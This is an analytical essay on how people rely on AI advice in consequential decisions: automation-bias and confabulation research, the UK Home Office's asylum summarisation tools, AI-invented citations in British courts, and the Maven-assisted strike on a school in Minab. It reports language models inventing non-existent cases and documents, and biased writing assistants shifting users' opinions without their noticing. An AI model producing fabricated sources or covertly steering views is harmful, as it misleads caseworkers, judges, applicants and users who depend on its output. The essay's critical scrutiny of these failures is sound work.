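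Earlier studies had shown that reactions to algorithms depend on who is deciding and what they have seen. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even if it still does better than a person. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts in one of these experiments gave such advice less weight than the lay participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A headquarters would therefore have to test its staff on its own system rather than assume that they favor or discount algorithmic advice.

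### What simulated choices can show

Because researchers assign the advice at random, these experiments can show that the advice, or the label on it, caused a difference. They are weaker evidence of how large the difference would be at work, and it is not clear whether they overstate or understate it.

The cadets had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, but nobody was waiting for the answer and no queue of cases was growing. According to the research that Horowitz and Kahn review, time pressure makes automation bias more likely. Real stakes may make it less likely, since the Israeli participants were most reluctant to trust the AI when more civilians might die. An officer in wartime faces both, and an experiment with neither can't show which effect would be stronger.

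Experience with the system also matters. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The AI in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time. An officer whose system has been right about 46 of the last 50 buildings could therefore become less watchful than she would in ten rounds of aircraft spotting with that AI, and an experiment that short could not detect the effect.

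The experiments also study people who decide alone and are free to disagree. But a headquarters might instruct its staff to accept any recommendation above a certain confidence score. An officer there would approve such recommendations because of the instruction, whatever her own attitude to AI, and testing her for automation bias would not reveal the cause. The West Point researchers make a similar point about procedures that require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

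### Reasons that people cannot observe

The studies of radiologists and cadets show that advice can move people, but not whether those people know it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements, and that when asked why they did something, they name a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

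In one demonstration, in a shop, they asked 52 people to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

In another experiment, students read about a woman applying for a job and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details of her file, such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee in the interview. They compared what the students said had influenced them with what had actually changed the ratings. For most qualities, the two barely matched. But the students' accounts closely matched the guesses of other people who had only heard the experiment described. Apparently both groups had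 drawn on the same widely held ideas about what ought to matter.

On this account, people's stated reasons are true when the real cause happens to be plausible. The officer may well be right that night deliveries influenced her, because they are an obvious reason to suspect a depot. She might also suspect that the recommendation influenced her, since it was on her screen and everyone has heard that people trust computers too much. She would be much less likely to notice the effect of the word "several" in the summary or of the order in which the summary presented the reports. Like the position of the stockings, these are influences nobody would think to give as a reason.

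In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair because participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the material. Someone who read only the version with the spilled coffee cannot work out what difference the coffee made. Smith and Miller also argued that the theory was hard to disprove, because it could explain accurate reports as lucky guesses. And a shopper who said that the last pair felt softer may have been telling the truth. If it felt softer because she touched it last, her reason was accurate but incomplete.

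The timing and form of the question also matter. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while working on a task, but are less reliable when they have to explain their behaviour afterwards. The officer needs less self-knowledge to write "the aid agency's list worries me" while she is still reading than to fill in a field headed "Reasons" after pressing "approve".

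### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately on only 13% of these trials. The figure was at most 26% even when it included participants who later said they had been suspicious.

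The others explained a choice they had not made. Some named features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings, which cannot have been why they chose the original face. Explanations for the swapped faces were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices, so a reader without the photographs could not have told them apart. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

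They found the same effect with other choices. In a supermarket, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then explained their preference while sampling the one they had not chosen. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In a survey about moral questions, 69% of 160 participants accepted at least one of two statements that the researchers had secretly reversed, and many argued for the opposite of the answer they had ticked minutes earlier.

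Choosing a jam is much less serious than classifying a building, and people probably notice more when they care about the outcome or know the subject well. Later studies also suggest that people who don't object to a change sometimes notice it at least partly. When Rieznik and colleagues repeated the experiment with political statements in Argentina in 2017, participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they did not report the alteration. Some people may also notice and say nothing, out of politeness or because they assume they made a mistake.

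In a 2013 study by a French team under Claire Petitmengin, a trained interviewer helped participants go back over the moment of choice in detail before asking for their reasons. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, whereas people normally miss about 80%. This is good evidence that people can recover more of how they chose than Nisbett and Wilson's account suggests, though few headquarters could provide an interviewer for every approval.

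The experiments show that people can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with their choice. They don't show that people usually do this when nobody has tricked them. The possibility is still a problem for decision records, because detail and confidence are not evidence that a rationale gives the real reason for the decision.

Giving reasons can also change what a person thinks. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered participants' answers to political questions, then asked some participants only to confirm the answers and others to argue for them as well. Both groups' opinions moved towards the altered answers, and the change was still measurable a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. An officer who approves based on a recommendation and then has to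 justify the approval in writing may end up more convinced that the building is a depot than she was when she approved. She may then be harder to persuade if the aid agency calls the next day. A form that requires reasons can therefore change the judgment it is meant to record.

### When people are asked whether the AI influenced them

After every film, the Australian researchers asked participants how the labels had affected their decision. For the clear films with correct labels, 52% of the answers were that the labels had no effect, 29% that they had a positive effect and 19% that they had a negative one. So nearly half of the answers reported an influence that the statistical analysis could not detect.

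Both could be true if the labels helped some people and confused others by about the same amount. Participants may also have mistaken agreement for influence. Someone who had already recognised a rifle when the label "rifle" appeared might feel that the label had helped, though it changed nothing. The trainees were overwhelmingly confident that they had chosen correctly, even when they had not, and were more confident with blurred films than with clear ones. This is a reason to doubt their judgement of their own reasoning.

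Research with language models has mostly found the opposite error, in which people are moved without noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for the assistant's side in the post, and their answers in a later survey leaned the same way. Most did not notice the assistant's bias or think it had influenced them.

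That assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now far out of date, and the study's topic was whether social media is good for society, on which few people hold firm views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, addressed the second weakness in two further experiments with 2,582 people, first released in 2024, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were again unaware of it. Telling them about the bias did not prevent the shift.

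In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) had participants read an answer from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and then judge the dilemma themselves. Participants' judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it.

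Many of the 80% who said the advice hadn't changed their minds may have been right. If advice changes the minds of one person in five, the other four are right to say it didn't change theirs. A difference between groups shows that the advice influenced somebody, but it doesn't identify whom. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence, which is plausible for the group as a whole. But an investigator with one officer's file could not use the result to show that the officer was wrong about whether advice had influenced her.

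People may be especially bad at recognising the influence of a system that misleads them. In a series of experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot (2024, *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*) found that participants who worked with a biased AI system became more biased themselves, and often did not realise how far it had influenced them. If this holds for officers, asking them whether the software affected their decision will be least reliable when the software is biased, which is when the answer matters most. However, none of these studies used serving officers and real case files, and a person who expects a superior to read her reasons may examine her own thinking more closely than an anonymous volunteer would.

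### Whether a rationale has to be faithful

Many lawyers and philosophers separate what caused a decision from what justifies it, so they would say that written reasons still have value despite this evidence. A mathematician may arrive at a theorem in a dream, and reviewers can check the proof without knowing that. Similarly, if the officer writes that lorries unloaded at night, her commander can look at the drone images. If the images show the lorries, and if lorries are a good enough reason, then the classification is justified even if the recommendation moved her.

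A superior can hold the officer to such a reason whether or not it influenced her decision, and the reason also binds her in later cases. If she treats night deliveries as decisive for this warehouse but ignores them for the next one, she will have to explain why. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people use reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and a group that argues well can reach good decisions even though its members have poor insight into their own minds.

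The argument is strongest when a reviewer has the whole file, enough time and a different point of view, and weaker when the reviewer sees only the reasons. A person who has already decided tends to look for support, so her note may contain three true statements in favour of "depot" and leave out the aid agency's list. Each statement would pass a check, but together they would mislead the reviewer. Before language models, a well-argued paragraph also showed that somebody had at least spent time on the case, but now the officer can ask the software to write one.

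There is a further problem, which no check of the individual file can solve. Armed forces often count the officer's approval as a second opinion on the AI's recommendation. How much that opinion is worth depends on how often she would have refused a bad recommendation. Suppose the system is right nine times out of ten, so that the odds in favour of any recommendation are 9 to 1 before she looks at it. If she approves 95% of the correct recommendations and 95% of the wrong ones, her approval leaves the odds where they were:

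9 × (95/95) = 9, or 90%.

Another officer approves 90% of the correct recommendations but only 30% of the wrong ones. After her approval, the odds are three times as high:

9 × (90/30) = 27, or about 96%.

Both officers could write the same sentence about lorries and the company register. The first officer would have found a sentence to justify almost any building, so this one would have played no part in her decision. The second officer's sentence describes evidence that separates the depots she approves from the seed stores she refuses. If headquarters treats both approvals as independent confirmation, it makes the same mistake as an analyst who counts one source twice.

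So a commander can use the officer's reasons to judge the warehouse if they are true and complete, even if they aren't faithful. But he can't learn from them which kind of officer he has. To find that out, he needs a record of her approvals and refusals for many buildings, and of what those buildings contained.

### What an approval with a written reason proves

At 14:35 the officer wrote, "Night deliveries and informant outweigh company register." This note, her approval and a timestamp that nobody can alter together prove that she took responsibility for the classification and could give this reason three minutes later, so nobody can accuse her lawyers of inventing it. An investigator can test the reason against the reports, and would find that she mentioned the company register but not the aid agency's list.

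The sentence doesn't prove that the deliveries persuaded her, or that she would have refused if the system had recommended the opposite. It also gives no reason to think she approved the recommendation without judging it herself. The experiments included soldiers who distrusted AI, trainees who ignored it and radiologists who made errors by following it. Someone in any of these groups could have sincerely written the same sentence.

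An initial judgment written before the AI output appeared would be better evidence. The fuller record of the warehouse decision includes one. If the officer had already written "arms depot" there, the recommendation could at most have made the officer more certain.

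## Government casework and courts: what the records show

The experiments in the previous section used invented or simulated cases. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tried AI summaries on real asylum claims. Its caseworkers decide whether to grant protection based largely on an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more.

### The asylum pilots

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense the transcript. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the pilot ran for two eight-week periods in two offices, which the ministry selected because they were available. In the first period 60 caseworkers had the tool and in the second 45 did, with a comparison group of 15 working without it each time. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those who had the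 tool took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% because the text was inaccurate or lacked information, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The pilot's other findings therefore cover only summaries that had passed this check. The pilot did not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults in the removed summaries, although the ministry could have tested that on closed cases.

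After the first period, 26 caseworkers answered a survey, so the published percentages represent very few people. The 77% who felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly works out to 20 people, the 42% who thought it gave the right amount of information to 11, and the 23% who were not fully confident in it to six. Only six caseworkers answered the second survey, and the ministry left their answers out.

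The summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. The lack of references also makes a decision harder to reconstruct. Suppose an applicant says on page 31 that the police searched her brother's house after she fled, and the summary omits this. The caseworker refuses the claim because the police have shown no interest in her since she left. The file contains the transcript and the refusal letter, but a reader can't tell whether the caseworker disbelieved this statement or overlooked it. If the summary had listed the pages it drew on, the reader would at least know that page 31 was not among them.

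The Home Office also tested Asylum Policy Search, which answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country from the ministry's country notes. It saved caseworkers an average of 37 minutes per case. Users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but they still had to open the full note. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that opposes both tools, points out that the country notes are summaries. Information in the tool's answer has therefore been selected twice, first for the note and then for the answer, and a reference to the note lets the caseworker check only the second selection.

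### Whether the summaries influenced anyone

The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers after the second period. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, and they thought it could not have, because it does not replace any stage of the process. But a summary can still affect how someone reads a transcript. A caseworker who has just read that a claim concerns a family dispute may skim the passages about the police.

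Eleven interviews would be weak evidence even if people knew exactly what had moved them. Suppose the summaries had swayed one caseworker in ten, and that everyone affected would notice and admit it. The chance that 11 caseworkers picked at random would include nobody affected is

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

So the ministry could easily have heard the same unanimous answer by chance. The experiments on advice suggest that many people do not notice such an influence, and staff may hesitate to tell their employer that they relied on software. The pilot was also a weak test of whether reliance grows, because its 334 cases amount to about three per participant in each period, which is hardly enough to make anyone complacent.

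The Home Office's only evidence that did not depend on self-knowledge came from reviewers, who checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar share met the standard in both groups. None of the faults they recorded concerned the tool. This makes a large drop in quality less likely, but the research note does not give the size of the sample, and the checking system had problems. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check how well the specialists assess quality. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that only 28% of those second checks on decisions had a satisfactory result in the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots.

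Alex Norris, the minister then responsible, defended the evaluation in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), noting that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. The ministry also acknowledged that the pilots were small, the offices were not representative, and the methods relied on what participants reported. It recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

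Even the time saved is hard to interpret. Ministers say that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing transcripts, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, since people who know the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything, and caseworkers told the Home Office that they used the summary as a refresher. But the average number of minutes saved doesn't show whether caseworkers read faster or read less. A log of which transcript pages each caseworker opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

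### Routine use in 2026

The policy search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a second written answer by Norris. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, describes the Home Office as using the tools in every asylum decision. Both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through a Microsoft platform. Open Rights Group had warned in its January paper that Microsoft regularly replaces model versions on that platform, which, if this is right, is another reason to record the exact version.

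Specialists no longer read every summary before use. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the Electronic Immigration Network, reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed the first review. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed it, which is 15% of the original sample.

The Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The comparison is rough, because the specialists applied different tests. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. Under the newer test, which the Home Office described in reply to a freedom of information request, a summary fails if it is no use for getting oriented in a case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but as Illingworth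 points out, a bad score for this cannot fail the summary. They might still reject a summary with a glaring gap as useless, but if they don't, the failure rate will understate omissions, which were the more common problem when researchers compared AI summaries of court files with their sources.

The Open Rights Group estimates that caseworkers processed about 70,000 cases in those months, so specialists checked roughly 0.3%. A random sample of 203 can measure an error rate reasonably well, but almost every summary now reaches caseworkers unchecked, and they have to catch the errors themselves. The inbox for reporting errors received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If only 1% of the 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers either missed most of the roughly 700 faulty summaries or did not report them.

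EIN reports that the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August that testing of the policy search tool had stopped. There is not yet good evidence that either tool speeds up the system as a whole. The Open Rights Group calculates that since April 2026 the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Staffing or policy could explain both changes, so they don't show that the software slowed decisions.

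### What applicants can find out

Turley wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim". Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that applicants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see or correct the summary made from it. The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt, and neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. The ministry says it is completing its entries retrospectively.

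This removes the reader most likely to spot an omission. The woman in the example knows that the police searched her brother's house and would check that the summary mentions it, but a caseworker who relies on the summary has no reason to. The warehouse owner is in a similar position, except that a headquarters cannot show him the summary before a strike. It would need a substitute, such as a second analyst who reads the reports before seeing the summary and then compares the two.

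The main legal challenge so far is a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The group published it in March 2026 as *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process*. The barristers concluded that the failure to tell applicants about the tools is likely to be unlawful. According to EIN, the 84-page opinion covers procedural fairness, data protection and equality law. In its announcement, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, the group says the opinion opens the way to challenges by applicants. The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group and does not have the authority of a judgment.

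The inspectorate may look into the tools as well. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspector asked the Open Rights Group for more information in October while planning next year's work. The inspectorate would not confirm its topics. The Home Office said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to navigate interview records and policy information, and that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

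### Missing reasons and unapproved software

Asylum files could lack a caseworker's reasons even before the summaries were introduced. Tuckett's inspectors examined 102 cases decided between January 2024 and June 2025. Staff had handled 11 of them under a streamlined process for granting claims, although the Home Office had told the inspectors that no such process was in use. Many of the 11 had no minute explaining the decision. The Home Office answered that caseworkers had recorded their reasons elsewhere in the case system, accessible through a "task card". It has since ended the practice and now requires a separate minute for every grant of refugee status.

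If that answer is right, the reasons existed, but professional inspectors who had the files did not find them. A soldier or judge would have no better chance of finding a rationale in an unfamiliar system.

The gap was in grants, which applicants have no reason to appeal. Officials may see less need to explain a decision that nobody will contest, but such decisions can also be wrong. When a Home Office team sampled 47 grants in 2025, it judged that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. Officers at a headquarters would be similarly tempted to explain less when they leave a building off the target list.

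Tuckett also found that caseworkers had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, where the rules did not permit it. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these instances. The practice may have been more widespread, since 38 of 252 caseworkers in a July 2025 staff survey said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions. The survey does not show how many of them broke the rules. Tapp (2026), in *Immigration*, told Parliament that the Home Office has been introducing Copilot for routine administrative work, so that tool, at least, was readily available.

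Unapproved software does more damage to the record than a poor official summary. An official tool can keep a log that an investigator can request. If a caseworker has an unapproved chatbot draft a refusal, the letter carries her name and fluent reasons she may only have skimmed, and the file may not show where those reasons came from. A ban alone does little about this. A field for declaring AI help would work only if staff could answer honestly without getting into trouble.

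An investigator also can't count on being able to ask the caseworker later. Tuckett reports that caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months, and that in the year or so to May 2025 they left at an annual rate of 42%. By the time an appeal reaches a judge, the file may hold the only surviving account of the decision. Military postings are also short.

Some records exist but stay closed to the people they concern. When somebody asked to see the business rules that govern the Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) system, the ministry released part of them and blacked out the rest. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, decided that this was lawful under an exemption that protects immigration controls. A person whose case the system picks out therefore cannot tell from the published rules why it did so, though an inspector with a right of access might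 be able to. Military systems have more secrets to protect, so a headquarters has to decide early who outside the chain of command may read the full record.

### Judges with an assistant

A refused applicant can appeal to a tribunal, where AI may summarise the case again. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot and may use it to prepare for hearings and write decisions. The backlog is 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and judges have two weeks after a hearing to decide. Copilot can index the evidence, summarise the parties' documents, write a timeline and list the disputed issues, which then go into a template for the decision. Judges may not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for the result.

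That division is harder to maintain in practice than to state. A judge who receives a list of five disputed issues will analyse those five. If the applicant raised a sixth in her witness statement and the software's list omits it, the software has affected the outcome without analysing anything. The judge's written reasons could deal faultlessly with every listed issue without revealing the omission.

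As a partial safeguard, judges in the tribunals can ask the software how fully their draft deals with the evidence and submissions, and whether the draft has missed anything. This could catch a point the judge forgot. But if the software compares the draft with its own summaries, it will miss whatever the summaries left out. The check would be more useful if the software compared the draft with the original documents.

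An appeal is supposed to be a second look at the case. If the caseworker and the judge both rely on AI summaries that omit the same relevant page, the judge can repeat the caseworker's mistake. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If the applicant has a lawyer, the lawyer can prevent it by pointing the judge to the page.

### Sources that do not exist

In 2026 a British judge searched for a government document that had helped defeat a Moroccan woman's asylum claim. The woman said she had fled with her child to escape a forced marriage. The refusal relied on a country note, supposedly from the Home Office, as evidence that she would be safe in Morocco. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), on the news site Bladi.net, reports that the note probably never existed. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), relaying an article in the *Guardian*,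 adds that the judge could not find it publicly and that the Home Office's own country information team could not confirm that it existed. The judge also saw signs of AI use in the earlier decision. RIA Novosti attributes the citation to the Home Office in one place and to the first tribunal in another, so it is unclear who introduced it.

The error was discoverable because the decision named a source that someone could look for. But the judge could only infer from the text that software was involved. An investigator would need the prompts and drafts to learn whether the writer had invented the note, copied it from a chatbot or mistaken its title.

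Prosecutors have made similar errors. Rowe's *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* describes an extradition appeal in which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, cited two cases that did not exist. The CPS accepted that they had probably come from generative AI. It said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it. The CPS then reviewed 78 other cases linked to the lawyer and found no concerns.

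According to this account, the document had passed through a human reviewer, but the signature gave little assurance that it was accurate. It is partly fair to blame the reviewer, because checking whether a case exists takes minutes, but reviewers may also lack the time or support to check.

In another case, a senior prosecutor relied in detail on a ruling that did not exist, and the false citation probably came from an AI-generated summary in an internet search, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*. She later said she had meant a real ruling from 15 years earlier, but two High Court judges called this explanation unsatisfactory. Her search history from that day would have been better evidence than her recollection, and it would have helped her if she remembered correctly.

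The lawyer Matthew Lee keeps a register of such errors in Britain. This case brought it to 101 entries, some confirmed and others only likely or disputed. He warns that the true number may be higher because many lower courts do not publish their decisions. The register cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many documents lawyers and officials have written with AI without making such errors.

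It also over-represents citations to nonexistent cases, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up precedents and can see when a case is in no database. Omissions are much harder to find. To discover that a summary left out page 31, someone has to read the transcript, know that a summary existed and get a copy of it.

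## AI-assisted targeting: what investigators could reconstruct

Outsiders can rarely check the evidence behind a military target the way a judge can look up a citation, because the headquarters' files are secret. Most of what the public knows about AI in real targeting decisions comes from officials and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, usually after something had gone wrong. The fullest account concerns a school in Iran that missiles destroyed on 28 February 2026.

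### From the database to the strike

The US process for targeting fixed sites such as buildings can begin years before a war. Analysts identify a site, describe its function and enter it in a database. US doctrine then calls for two checks. *Vetting* tests whether the intelligence about the target is accurate. *Validation* tests whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules for the operation. Schools and hospitals belong on a separate no-strike list. For the remaining targets, planners choose weapons, estimate the harm to civilians and set priorities, and a commander approves the result.

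*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that has grown over decades. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last day or two before a strike.

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 sources of data in one program, where staff can plan a strike from the target to the weapon. In September 2026 Bloomberg published a reconstruction of Maven's role in Iran, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Staff use Maven after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. In past conflicts they spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they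 did much of that work in minutes.

Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also drafts legal justifications for strikes. If so, a target file may contain a fluent legal argument that no lawyer wrote. An investigator would need to know who or what drafted it and whether a lawyer changed it.

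The speed is deliberate. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises. About 20 people did work comparable to that of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and the corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions evenly, each decision would get

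20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 seconds.

That may be enough to confirm a target somebody has recently examined, but not to discover that an old description of a building is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian authorities put the toll at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which still had a naval base next door.

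Much of the site's history is public. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters also found the school's website, which had photographs of pupils, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

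In September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Press reports differ on which war crime it was. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* names indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) names an attack on a civilian object. Public evidence can support the finding about verification, because it shows what planners could have found out. The finding that the failure went beyond negligence depends partly on what they knew or ignored, which is much harder to judge without their records.

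The main claims about the strike rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed a working school | Photographs, satellite images, casualty records | Yes |
| The site looked like a school by 2018 | Satellite images | Yes |
| The missiles were American | Unnamed officials and the UN mission; the US has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base | Partly |
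| An analyst recorded changes by 2019 | Unnamed officials | No |
| The site emerged from Maven as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials | No |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Unnamed officials | No |
| There is no evidence that Maven was at fault | Palantir | No |

Press accounts have disagreed since March about whether to blame people or AI. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The New York Times reported that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff had also relied too much on Maven.

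These accounts are compatible. People classified the site as military and failed to update the entry, and the software then carried the entry into the strike plan. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images would have revealed the school. That may be true of a system instructed to make those checks, but the site went through Maven and, according to the officials, came out as a recommended target.

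Figures on Maven's accuracy don't help much here because they measure how well objects are recognised in images. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The problem at Minab was an old label on a known building. Even a system that recognised every object correctly would not have corrected the label unless somebody had used it to compare the label with the building.

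### A note in another system

The officials told Bloomberg that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. According to *Problemi u Pentagonu*, a second-hand account in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note saying so would have been grounds for taking the building off the target list, whereas a note listing only physical changes, such as a new wall and a separate gate, would have left the next reader to work out what they meant. The Pentagon has not released the note, which would show whether the analyst identified the building as a school.

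Either way, the note did not change the entry that reviewers relied on. Confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of review, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. The reviewers may therefore have had sincere reasons. If one of them had written "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility" when approving the strike, that could have been an accurate record of their reasoning, even though the target was a school.

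Such a rationale protects nobody unless it also states when someone last confirmed the listing and what source they used. If several approvals rely on the same old entry, they are still based on only one source, even though an audit log showing that five reviewers opened the file would look like evidence of care.

The officer in the warehouse case attached a condition to her classification. An entry for the Minab site could have included a similar condition, such as "valid only while no civilians use the building", and the date of the last check. A later analyst who saw a new wall would then have known which entry to challenge. But the analyst would also have needed permission to change that entry, or at least to attach a doubt to it where the next reviewer would see it.

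### A check that everyone left to someone else

Several groups could have compared the entry with a recent image. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is not clear why. According to Albergotti, however, human reviewers commonly request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images when they notice something odd. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a warning they would have received only if somebody had requested a comparison. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had.

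Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data Maven uses or for finding errors in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed at Minab. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has since called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*, a commentators' newsletter.

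Palantir could be right about its responsibilities and the officials right about what staff expected. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that in February Maven did this inadequately or not at all. That supports Palantir's claim that such checking was not the software's job, but also the officials' claim that some staff relied on a check the software was not making. The training material and the screens that staff saw would be better evidence than either side's statements.

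Central Command also had a team for reducing civilian harm, whose work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of targets. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, so staff could skip one without breaking a rule. Investigators could find such a gap in a record only if it listed every expected check and marked the ones nobody had done.

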